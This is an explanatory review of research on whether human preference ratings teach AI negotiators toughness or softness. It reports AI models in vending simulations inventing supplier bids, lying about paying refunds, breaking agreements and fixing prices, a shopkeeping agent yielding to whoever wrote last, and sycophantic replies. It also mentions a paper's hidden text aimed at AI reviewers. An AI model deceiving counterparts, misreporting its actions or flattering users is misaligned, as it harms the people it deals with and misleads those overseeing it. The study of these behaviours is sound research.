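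*From the Field to the Laboratory* (Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments by the psychologist Peter Carnevale and co-authors on how surveillance affects negotiators. Negotiators whose constituents could observe them used more threats and other pressure tactics, even without being asked to be tough, and tried harder to raise their own status. Cooperation fell even when the constituents did not hold them accountable for the settlement. The effect also varied with gender. Men relied on contentious tactics when watched, but without surveillance women were more contentious than men.

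In other studies the constituents did express a view. *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues* (2009), by Wolfgang Steinel, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people negotiated as sellers for a group that contained hawks and doves. A minority of hawks was enough to make the sellers bargain competitively. They became more conciliatory only when every constituent called for cooperation. An earlier version of the paper (2007) gives the size of two of the experiments. In one, with 132 people, hawkish minorities had influence regardless of whether the group would supposedly vote on the deal by majority or by unanimity. In the other, with 87, hawks had more influence than doves even when the two factions were equally large.

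Under a unanimity rule, it makes sense to listen to a hawkish minority, because one hawk could block the deal. Under majority rule, the doves could approve it alone, yet the sellers still bargained competitively. The researchers conclude that representatives give more weight to hawkish messages than to dovish ones. Favouring the hawks may be reasonable at the start of a negotiation, since a seller can lower a high demand later but will struggle to raise a low one. But a seller who keeps bargaining competitively is no longer doing what most of the group asked.

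Such toughness can leave both sides worse off when a negotiation covers more than price. Suppose the phone's seller is moving house and would pay $40 to have the phone collected this week, while the buyer would put the trouble of collecting it this week at only $10. A seller who thinks only about price might get $180 with collection next week. If they instead agree on $165 with collection this week, the seller gets the equivalent of $205, which is $25 more, and the buyer's total cost is $175, which is $5 less.

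Aaldering and De Dreu (2012), in *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, studied negotiations that allowed mutually beneficial trades. They varied whether most constituents were hawks or doves and whether the minority had high or low status. Representatives found more of these trades when most constituents were doves, but only if the hawkish minority had low status. When the hawkish minority had high status, the agreements were as poor as those reached for a hawkish majority. *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes* (2018) also found that, in negotiations over several issues, representatives with dovish constituencies got better results for their own side and for the two sides combined.

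In Aaldering and De Dreu's experiment, representatives with a dovish majority and a high-status hawkish minority may have reached poorer joint results because they settled too quickly instead of looking for trades. Of all the groups, they saw their constituency as the most cooperative and were the most confident that it would approve the deal, so fear of disappointing the hawks may not explain the loss. Giving way too easily and bargaining too hard can both lead to poor joint results, so we can't tell from the size of a loss which one caused it.

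### Preferring toughness and expecting others to prefer it

Constituents' own choices are better evidence of what they like, but the findings conflict. In the dissertation *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation*, people tended to select representatives whose offers matched their own expectations. They also judged those representatives' performance more favourably and were more likely to rehire them, whatever the outcome of the negotiation. The bias was the same whether a mismatched offer was above or below what they expected, and they didn't learn to overcome it. Such people would reward a tough negotiator only if they expected toughness.

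PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a study in which voters did favour a hard bargainer. In a game, students each received €40 to invest in preventing dangerous climate change, and could keep what was left if their group succeeded. In some groups, students formed "countries" of three, and each country elected one member to play for it. Voters preferred representatives who used extortion, which means contributing less than a fair share and pushing others to make up the difference. Voters stood to gain from this because they could keep whatever their country didn't contribute.

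Preference data would directly show only what raters themselves want from a negotiator. If raters like compromise but human negotiators wrongly believe that people want toughness, training on the raters' comparisons will make a model more conciliatory than a human representative. The standard method also gives each vote the same weight, so if a fifth of the raters were hawkish, they wouldn't get the extra influence that hawkish constituents had over the sellers in Steinel and colleagues' study.

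The mistaken belief could still affect a model through the example answers it learns from before the comparisons begin. A person who writes a negotiating example is acting as a representative and may write a tougher reply than they would choose as a client. Rating instructions could have a similar effect. If a developer asks a rater which reply the seller would prefer, the rater has to guess what someone else wants and might overestimate how tough the seller wants to be. Developers could measure the difference by asking one group of raters which reply they would want sent for themselves and another group which reply a client would want.

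### Predictions about raters

If raters judge as survey respondents do, a compromise should score better when the model proposes it. Brutger found that respondents from the president's own party approved most of presidents who initiated the deal. Another experiment used an economic dispute instead of a military one. A foreign company sues the US government for more than $15 billion, the government vows to fight, and one side then proposes settling for 20% of the claim. Brutger concludes from the security and economic experiments together that leaders can reduce or remove the public penalty for compromise by proposing it themselves. *Concessions for Concession's Sake* (Assouline and Trager, 2021) also found, in representative samples of Jewish Israelis and of Palestinians, that approval of a settlement could change substantially while its terms stayed the same.

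In the phone sale, raters should therefore prefer a model that offers $160 to one that accepts the buyer's offer of $160, especially if they identify with the seller. Training on that preference can lose the seller money, because a model that proposes $160 early gives up $15 whenever the buyer was about to offer $175.

Based on the evidence on even splits, onlookers' ratings should peak near the price they consider fair and change little among prices far below it. A developer could test this by showing raters the same polite conversation with final prices from $120 to $200. If ratings kept rising up to $200, the Arctic result would not carry over to sales. If the test were repeated with an insulting buyer, raters should give low-priced sales lower ratings and be more willing to see the model walk away.

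A model's reputation is harder to test because firm replies often include a promise. Suppose two transcripts end with the same $170 offer, one after several firm replies and the other after several accommodating ones. The experiments on hawkish leaders imply that raters would score the offer higher after the firm replies. But if one of those replies called $200 final, raters may mark the model down for inconsistency, and the two effects could cancel out. The firm replies should therefore defend the price without calling it final or setting a deadline.

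The order in which raters see transcripts may also matter. In a face-to-face survey of 2,513 people in India, Charaniya (2025) found that telling respondents about a dispute India had settled peacefully modestly raised their support for settling with its neighbours. Raters who have just read a negotiation that ended in a good compromise might likewise be a little more willing to choose conciliation in the next one. Tests of these predictions should therefore show the transcripts in random order.

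## What people preferred when they compared AI bargaining transcripts

Surveys about presidents can only suggest how raters would judge an AI negotiator. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had language models haggle as buyers and sellers, showed crowd workers pairs of the resulting dialogues, and asked which was better. They then fitted a formula to the answers and trained a buyer model on the dialogues people preferred.

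The dialogues came from AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets for nine kinds of product, including cameras, drones and wine. The buyer's spending limit and the seller's cost are private. The seller's opening price for the item the buyer wants is above that limit, so the buyer can get it only if the seller lowers the price. In the dialogues that people rated, the seller also stocked three cheaper versions, which the buyer could afford at the asking price, and the instructions allowed both sides to deceive.

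### What the raters were asked

Oh and colleagues recruited 180 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each product, and gave each worker 20 pairs of dialogues. In ten pairs, both buyers got the item they wanted but paid different prices, and in the other ten, the buyers ended up with different items.

The raters had no stake in the sale, but every question had them judge from the buyer's point of view. They chose which negotiation was more favourable to the buyer, which was closer to a real decision, and which strategy seemed better for the buyer. The wording also emphasised results. The first question listed the outcome, the budget and the product's features as things to consider, and the strategy question mentioned price and cheaper alternatives. No question asked whether the buyer had been fair, honest or pleasant, or how the seller might feel.

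The researchers paid $1.45 for a survey they expected to take ten minutes. It took 26 minutes on average, or about 78 seconds to read each pair of dialogues and answer three questions. A line under each sample dialogue gave the final price and product, so a hurried rater could have answered from those lines alone.

One sample pair of transcripts shows how hard it is to tell what a rater was rewarding. Both buyers want the same camera. One offers $450, says it can't exceed $500, and pays $500. The other offers $400, politely asks for $450, and pays that. Both raise their offers by $50, so they concede the same amount from different starting points. A rater who picks the $450 deal might like the price, the low opening offer or the courteous request.

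The attention check may have strengthened the preference for low prices. Oh and colleagues kept only raters who gave the expected answer to the first question in at least seven of the first ten pairs. These were the same-item pairs, so the expected answer was presumably the cheaper deal. If so, the check removed people who preferred a more expensive but friendlier negotiation, along with people who weren't reading. The check was also weak, since someone answering at random would pass about 17% of the time. The researchers don't report how many of the 180 passed.

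### Three measures and their weights

The formula describes each deal with three numbers:

- consumer surplus = (buyer's limit − deal price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)
- negotiation power = (opening price − deal price) / (opening price − seller's cost)
- acquisition ratio = how closely the item bought matches the item wanted, with 1 for the item itself

The match score comes from a text-embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. A digital camera scores 0.78 as a substitute for the camera the buyer wanted, and a film camera scores 0.57.

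Oh and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model to find the weights that best explained the raters' choices:

score = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Suppose the seller's cost is $300, the opening price is $600 and the buyer's limit is $500. The table gives the score for several endings, assuming the substitute has the same cost and opening price.

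| Ending | Consumer surplus | Negotiation power | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted item for $500 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Wanted item for $400 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Wanted item for $350 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 | 2.60 |
| Substitute for $350 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 2.38 |
| No deal | – | – | – | 0 |

Cutting the price from $400 to $350 adds 0.40, while accepting the substitute subtracts 0.22, the same effect as paying about $28 more. Two of the three terms therefore reward a lower price, and the third rewards getting the right item.

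The match has the largest weight but isn't necessarily the most important term. Even the worst substitute in the study had a match of 0.56, so buying the wrong item could lower the total by at most 0.48, equivalent to about $60 in this example.

Despite its name, negotiation power measures only the price, not how the buyer got it. The score rises as much when a seller drops the price unprompted as when the seller gives in to a threat. For any one item, a lower price also raises consumer surplus and negotiation power in a fixed proportion, so it is hard to tell how much weight each deserves. The separate figure of 0.88 is therefore not good evidence that raters admired a buyer for pushing the seller to a lower price.

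### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested how well their full score and a measure based only on the buyer's profit predicted which of two dialogues a rater would choose. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a measure favours the first dialogue more strongly in a pair where the rater chose the first than in a pair where the rater chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The full score reached 0.80 and the profit measure 0.68.

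Most of that gain probably came from the pairs with different items. When both buyers get the same item, the full score and the profit measure always rank the cheaper deal higher. They can rank the deals differently when one buyer settles for a cheaper item. For example, a buyer with $500 might pay the full $250 asking price for a basic action camera, or get the camera it wanted for $450. Profit is higher with the action camera, because the buyer keeps $250 instead of $50, but the full score is higher with the wanted camera, at 2.20 to 1.37. The higher AUC is therefore good evidence that raters cared about getting the right item, but little evidence of whether they cared how the buyer behaved.

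Readers also can't work out the size of the raters' majorities from the published weights, because Oh and colleagues rescaled them to add up to 3. They did this on the grounds that only the weights' relative sizes matter, which is true for ranking deals, but the Bradley–Terry probabilities depend on the absolute sizes. A gap of 0.40 would mean that 60% of raters preferred the $350 deal if the original weights were the same as the published ones, but 88% if the originals were five times larger. A developer would need the original weights to predict how far training would push a model towards hard bargaining.

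### Nobody voted on walking away

Oh and colleagues set the formula's score for a failed negotiation at zero, citing economic work on what parties lose when they fail to agree. They don't describe any pair in which raters compared a deal with a walkout, so the ratings show that raters preferred the wanted item to a substitute, but not how much they valued closing a deal.

Scoring a failed deal as zero strongly discourages toughness. In the example, a buyer who pays the full $500 limit scores 1.40, even though it would be no worse off financially if it walked away. Suppose the seller offers $400 and the buyer could hold out for $350 at the risk of losing the sale. A buyer that cared only about money would compare savings of $100 and $150, and should hold out only if the risk is below a third. A buyer that maximised the score would compare 2.20 with 2.60, and should hold out only if the risk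 is below about 15%.

So a model trained on this score would probably close more deals and take fewer risks than one trained on profit, and its caution would come largely from the researchers' assumption. Raters might share that assumption, or they might admire a buyer who refuses a poor offer. Respondents in Gottfried and Trager's Arctic study, for example, approved much less of a president who settled for under half.

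### What training on the preferred dialogues changed

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to imitate the buyer in dialogues that people had preferred. Unlike RLHF, this method uses no reward model and doesn't train the buyer away from the rejected dialogues. The model also learns to copy the buyer's private reasoning, which doesn't appear in the sample dialogues from the survey.

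The researchers tested the buyer against a seller model absent from the training data. They also tested the original model after giving it the scoring formula and telling it to maximise its score. Because failed negotiations score zero, dividing the average score by the deal rate gives the average score of completed deals.

| gpt-oss-20b as buyer | Items on sale | Deal rate | Score | Score per completed deal |
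|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One | 89.3% | 1.325 | 1.48 |
| Fine-tuned | One | 89.6% | 1.332 | 1.49 |
| Given the formula | One | 91.3% | 1.413 | 1.55 |
| Original | Several | 65.3% | 0.986 | 1.51 |
| Fine-tuned | Several | 93.1% | 1.459 | 1.57 |
| Given the formula | Several | 86.6% | 1.410 | 1.63 |

Fine-tuning changed almost nothing when only one item was on sale and price was the only thing to bargain over. When several items were on sale, the deal rate rose by 28 percentage points. About nine-tenths of the improvement in the score came from closing more deals, and the rest came from better deals. If raters had taught the buyer to refuse concessions, the deal rate would more likely have fallen.

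The raters' preferences may not explain this result, though. The researchers did not fine-tune a second model on the rejected dialogues or on a random mixture. If all the rated dialogues ended in a sale, as the survey's design suggests, imitating any of them could have taught the model to close a sale. The researchers also did not measure how much the fine-tuned buyer conceded or how often it threatened to leave.

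The formula made stronger models bargain harder on price without losing many sales. With one item on sale, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised its average profit from $22.50 to $30.70 per attempt, while its deal rate fell from 99.6% to 99.1%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 went from $6.10 to $19.60 and still closed 99.8% of its negotiations. But these models were prompted to push the price as low as they could while avoiding a failed deal.

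Sonnet 4.5 earned even more with a more rigid method, in which its offers started at half the buyer's budget and rose on a fixed schedule, however the seller responded. It made $40.60 per attempt, although about a third of its negotiations ended without a deal. The survey didn't offer raters the choice of this negotiator, which might appeal to someone who wanted the money but probably not to someone who needed the item.

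The researchers evaluated the improved buyers with their own score and an AI judge, Google's Gemma 3, rather than with human raters. Gemma 3 usually preferred the dialogues produced with the formula. They asked it much the same question as they had asked the raters, with the same reminder to consider outcome, budget and features. Its preference suggests that the buyers got better results by those criteria, but doesn't show whether people would like how they bargained.

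### Twenty raters or 180

An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), reports recruiting twenty participants, which differs from the number in the later version. Yet the weights and AUC figures in the two papers are identical to four decimal places.

A new survey of 180 people would almost certainly have changed the weights at least slightly, so both papers probably report the same data. Twenty may be the number of raters per product, which the 2025 paper could have mistakenly given as the total. Neither paper explains the difference, which matters because 180 people judging 20 pairs each would make 3,600 comparisons, while 20 people would make only 400, spread over nine products. Only the 2026 paper mentions the attention check, but the weights didn't change, so the researchers either had already applied it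 in 2025 or did not refit the weights after applying it.

The first public version of the 2025 paper also contained hidden text meant to get praise from AI reviewers. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis, though it isn't evidence against the survey. The 2026 version appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference.

### When people can't easily see the better result

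People who use an AI negotiator can rarely compare two prices for the same item side by side, as the AgoraBench raters could. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. The researchers ran four versions of the market, and in two of them they randomly gave some people a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5.

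Opus, the stronger model, got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants barely noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that could easily arise by chance.

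The AI was bargaining on behalf of these participants, with their real money and possessions at stake, yet training a model on their ratings would have done little to make it bargain harder. They compared whole bundles of purchases and sales, where a few dollars are easy to miss. The preference for low prices in AgoraBench may therefore depend on raters seeing two prices for the same item.

Some participants had asked for aggressive bargaining and others for friendly bargaining. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices after accounting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. But participants chose their own instructions, and nobody asked them to compare an aggressive transcript with a friendly one.

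### Toughness at a fixed price

Testing whether raters like toughness itself would require holding the item and price constant, varying the threats or the tone, and asking people which negotiation they preferred. Oh and colleagues did not do this, and their formula can't answer the question either. If two buyers get the same camera for $450, one by threatening to leave and the other by asking nicely, the formula gives them the same score and predicts an even split among raters, even though every rater might prefer the polite buyer.

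A limited search found no experiment of this kind. The closest, *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), gave AI negotiators different emotions, but its seven human annotators only identified the emotions in the messages and did not choose between negotiations. The outcomes also changed with the emotions. About 87% of negotiations with an angry buyer ended in rejection and 0.4% in acceptance, while happy buyers reached more agreements but won smaller concessions. Even if raters had compared the negotiations and preferred the happy buyer, they might simply have wanted a deal.

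*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares the tactics in players' messages with their results in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and conquest. Players who built rapport, apologised or paid compliments tended to gain more territory, but they also wrote more. This gives raters some reason to favour a conciliatory manner if they reward what works, but the study did not measure approval.

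Li and colleagues also found that crowd workers' labels for these tactics agreed poorly with experts'. Raters may therefore disagree about whether a message is conciliatory, which would make their votes on manner noisier than those on price.

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes experiments that set an AI negotiator's warmth and dominance and measure how its counterpart responds. The same technique could produce transcripts for raters to compare, if someone edited them so that the offers and final price matched. Jeong and colleagues came close to this with their sugar bowl messages, in which every buyer opened at the same price, but they asked people to guess which buyer had got the better deal rather than which they preferred.

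The AgoraBench data could also give a provisional answer. Oh and colleagues describe the preference dataset as a public release, so other researchers could label each buyer's messages for threats, flat refusals and courtesy. They could then add a fourth term to the formula. A positive weight on threats would mean that raters tended to prefer threats even after accounting for price and item. The weight would be uncertain if threats and low prices often occurred together, as they might, and the attention check may have removed some of the people who disliked hard bargaining.

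## Raters who are parties to the dispute

Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a flatmate has more at stake than the AgoraBench workers, who judged other people's shopping, because the reply may judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on how people in that position respond to a model that takes their side. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third.

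In the first experiment, 804 people in the United States each read one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others say who was at fault. Forum users had blamed the poster in all four, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read either GPT-4o's own sycophantic reply or a non-sycophantic one, written in the same style, that used the forum users' arguments to tell the poster they were wrong.

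In the second experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The added experiment reused the imagined quarrels with 801 people, some of whom were told that a person had written the reply.

Participants then rated how right they had been and how good the reply was. They also rated three statements about repairing the conflict: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how ratings in the sycophantic condition differed from those in the non-sycophantic one.

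| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

People therefore gave higher marks to the replies that left them less willing to make up. In the live chats, sycophancy lowered willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The text of the 2025 paper misprints this effect as 0.49, but the confidence interval beside it runs from −0.75 to −0.22, the paper's figure shows −0.49, and the journal version corrects the sign.

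Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. In the non-sycophantic condition, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. But participants in the first experiment were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages are partly a second measure of whether they believed they were right.

### How large a majority this implies

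Each participant dealt with only one version of the model, so nobody chose between a flattering reply and a critical one, but the ratings allow a rough estimate of how often people would prefer the flattering one. In the live chat, the sycophantic model's quality rating was 0.46 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.66, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 within each group. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random participant from the sycophantic group would have given a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time. Optimising on a 59% majority with a penalty weight of 0.1 would move a model from flattering the user half the time to about 97% of the time.

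Ordinary preference data would probably show a smaller gap, because few pairs of drafts include one that calls the user's conduct morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the 9% may therefore be a penalty for scolding. The sycophantic condition was more realistic, because when Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the sycophantic version's.

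The researchers also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had blamed, and on average the models sided with the author in 51% of cases. This fits the idea that raters' preferences had already shaped these models, but the researchers did not compare models before and after preference-based fine-tuning, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

These experiments don't support Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that raters who write their own prompts reward sycophancy more, since the quality gap was larger for imagined quarrels than for real ones. But the comparison is unfair because people with real quarrels had a long conversation, while those with imagined ones read a single reply. The result still suggests that a paid rater who imagines being the user can acquire the user's bias.

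Asking raters to pick the more objective reply may not help. In the live chat, 7% of participants in the sycophantic condition described the model as objective or unbiased in their written comments, about the same as the 8% in the other condition.

### A taste for toughness, or for being right?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophantic replies discourage repair by keeping users focused on themselves. In the live chats, the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than the non-sycophantic one did, and it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. However, the researchers didn't vary these mentions independently of sycophancy. A model instructed to call someone's actions unjustified will usually have to say whom they hurt, so the sycophantic model's fewer mentions could be a by-product of taking the user's side.

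The raters may have liked being told they were right, rather than liking tough advice, because being right in these quarrels also implied not apologising. The imagined quarrels all came from posters whom the forum had blamed. Telling such a person that they did nothing wrong removes the reason to apologise, even if the reply never recommends standing firm. A seller who had already decided to offer the phone for $170 might be just as pleased with a model that called $170 a sensible price.

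In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave some participants a reply that sounded like a close friend and others a machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality or on willingness to repair. Participants responded more to the verdict than to its warmth.

An experiment could separate the two tastes by varying the verdict and the advice independently. Suppose a seller complains to a model that a buyer has insulted them by offering $120 for the $200 phone. The model could give any of four replies:

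| Reply | Verdict on the seller | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "That offer was insulting. Hold at $200." | Right | Firm |
| "That offer was insulting. I'd still offer $170 to get it sold." | Right | Conciliatory |
| "That was a normal opening offer. I'd still hold at $200." | Wrong | Firm |
| "That was a normal opening offer. Offer $170." | Wrong | Conciliatory |

Cheng and colleagues' conditions resemble the first and last replies. The first two replies should get the best ratings if people mainly want to hear that they are right, while the first and third should get the best ratings if people like toughness. The experiment would need some sellers who want to hold out and others who would rather settle, because a seller set on $200 could take any advice to concede as disagreement.

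The answer would matter to a developer. If raters respond to the verdict, a model could agree that $120 was a poor offer, recommend $170 anyway, and lose little approval. If they respond to the advice, training will penalise any model that recommends a compromise.

### When the customer is typing

Anthropic's *Project Vend* gave a model a job in which pleasing the person it was talking to meant giving way. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

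The customers were Anthropic employees, and they soon talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes. It let other people use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius praised the argument and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again, apparently because it agreed with whoever had written to it last.

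Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests, but had no version of Claude without that training to compare it with. Eagerness to please also doesn't explain all of the losses. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit. Claudius also priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't checked what they cost. The discounts are better evidence of softness, because Claudius gave up money after customers pressed it to.

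A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes what happened after the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also got a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, whose job included stopping the giveaways.

After Cash became Claudius's manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so if that model tends to please whoever is writing to it, Cash would be a weak check on Claudius. Many of the requests may also have been reasonable,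 since customers sometimes deserve refunds.

Anthropic again suspected that training was the cause, writing that the models did business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks, even though the models received no special training for shopkeeping. The company gives much of the credit to the compulsory checks and says that better prompts reduced the unwise discounts. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed, but a soft model evidently doesn't have to stay soft in every setting.

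By June 2026, Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run shops and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that humans probably couldn't run the vending machine much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In a trial with about 25 of Fortune's journalists, another of the company's agents rejected a fake letter on hotel notepaper that presented a request as officially approved. Rejecting a forgery is different from refusing a customer who pleads for 10% off, however. A worker at the company's San Francisco shop said that the most consistent thing customers do is try to barter with the AI, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

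### The same family of models, without mercy

Later Claude models have treated customers very differently in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year. Some simulated customers demand refunds, and the score is the money left at the end. Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182, but it ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rival agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Futurism reports that in an earlier test Claude sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a steep markup.

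A company that had blamed its AI shopkeeper's generosity on training to be helpful also produced models that ignored a refund request and invented bids. Of these two behaviours, only ignoring the request is toughness, because inventing bids is a deception that a soft negotiator could also use.

The instructions may explain much of the difference. The simulation has told models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, which goes well beyond Claudius's task of making a profit. The models were also newer and the customers weren't real. Training a model to be helpful could lead it to refuse the refunds if it prioritises the wishes of whoever wrote its instructions, or to pay them if it prioritises those of the person complaining.

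The behaviour doesn't follow a steady trend either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 did neither, although it still sometimes fixed prices. It also performed worse, but its better conduct may not have been the cause. On its highest effort setting, it did about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

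### What each kind of rating would teach

Cheng and colleagues measured ratings but trained no model on them, and nobody rated the model's behaviour in Project Vend. Predictions about training on either kind of rating are therefore inferences.

If principals rate the replies, the Cheng results suggest that the model will learn to endorse whatever position the principal brings. Some principals want the model to be gentle rather than firm. In Anthropic's Project Deal, one employee told Claude that it mattered to seem nice and not a haggler, because the buyers would be coworkers. Training could therefore make the model tougher for some users and softer for others without changing its average concession, and a developer who measured only the average would miss this.

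Quarrels about past conduct should be an exception. In these, principals' ratings should favour toughness on average, because an apology, unlike an offer of $170, admits a fault. Some users already half want to apologise, and a model that protects their self-image could talk them out of it. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them.

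Having counterparts rate the replies would probably lead to more concessions. A customer comparing a reply that grants a 25% discount with one that refuses it has an obvious reason to choose the discount. The pressure to concede would be weaker if customers rated single conversations, since they wouldn't know what price they could have had. The sugar bowl sellers, for example, reported no significant loss of satisfaction when tough buyers paid them less. Counterparts may therefore reward concessions they can see rather than low prices. A shop's model could exploit this by quoting $250 for the phone and then granting $50 off.

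A developer might also train a model on principals' ratings and then have it talk to counterparts, as a shop does when it uses a general assistant for its customer chat. In most assistant conversations, the person typing is also the principal, so serving the principal and pleasing whoever is typing lead to the same replies. The model therefore can't learn from the ratings which of the two rules to follow. The rules lead to different replies only when the person typing isn't the principal, as in the shop's chat, where the shop is the principal and a customer is typing.

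A simple test would show whether a model has learned to give way to the person it is talking to. In one version, the seller tells the model that the buyer has offered $120 and says it's all they can afford, and asks for a reply to send. In the other, the model already has the seller's instructions and the buyer types the same words to it directly. The model represents the seller in both versions, and the facts and the offer are the same, so a lower price in the second would mean that the model gives way to the person in the conversation. To train the model not to do this, a developer could collect comparisons in which the seller rates the model's replies to the buyer.

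## Trained models in simulated international crises

In simulated international crises, language models usually bargain with each other, so there is no customer or user to please. These simulations don't measure what raters prefer, but if raters had taught models to be tough or soft, it might show in how trained models handle a dispute over territory. The ideal test would compare the same model before and after RLHF, with nothing else changed.

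Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a rough version of that test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, using models that are now several generations old. Eight nations, all run by copies of one language model, dealt with each other for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each copy wrote private notes on its situation and then picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements and disarmament to nuclear attack. Another model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences. The researchers ran ten games per model in each of three scenarios, including a neutral one that began without any attack. They scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with posturing at 4.

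Four of the five models had gone through RLHF, and GPT-4-Base had not. These are the results for the neutral scenario:

| Model | RLHF | Nuclear actions | Other violent actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | Yes | 0% | 0.03% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | Yes | 0.2% | 2.6% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | No | 7.1% | 5.7% | 19.1 |

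GPT-4-Base chose nuclear actions far more often than the other models, yet its average score was slightly below GPT-3.5's. The score adds up actions, so many mild steps can match a few extreme ones. Judging by the published averages, the eight GPT-3.5 nations took about 575 actions per game, twice as many as the GPT-4-Base nations, and roughly half of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing. More than half of GPT-4-Base's score came from nuclear strikes. The models with RLHF mostly avoided extreme violence but weren't consistently milder in other ways. Training could produce this pattern if raters strongly disliked violence but had no firm view on hard bargaining. Raters in the phone example could similarly almost eliminate one ugly threat while making firm replies more common.

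But unlike the other models, GPT-4-Base lacked instruction training as well as RLHF, so it may have handled the whole task badly. Because its context window was short, the researchers also had to leave out the list of past actions and show it only the summaries of consequences. They report that this omission made no significant difference in their checks, so the lack of instruction training is the more serious confound.

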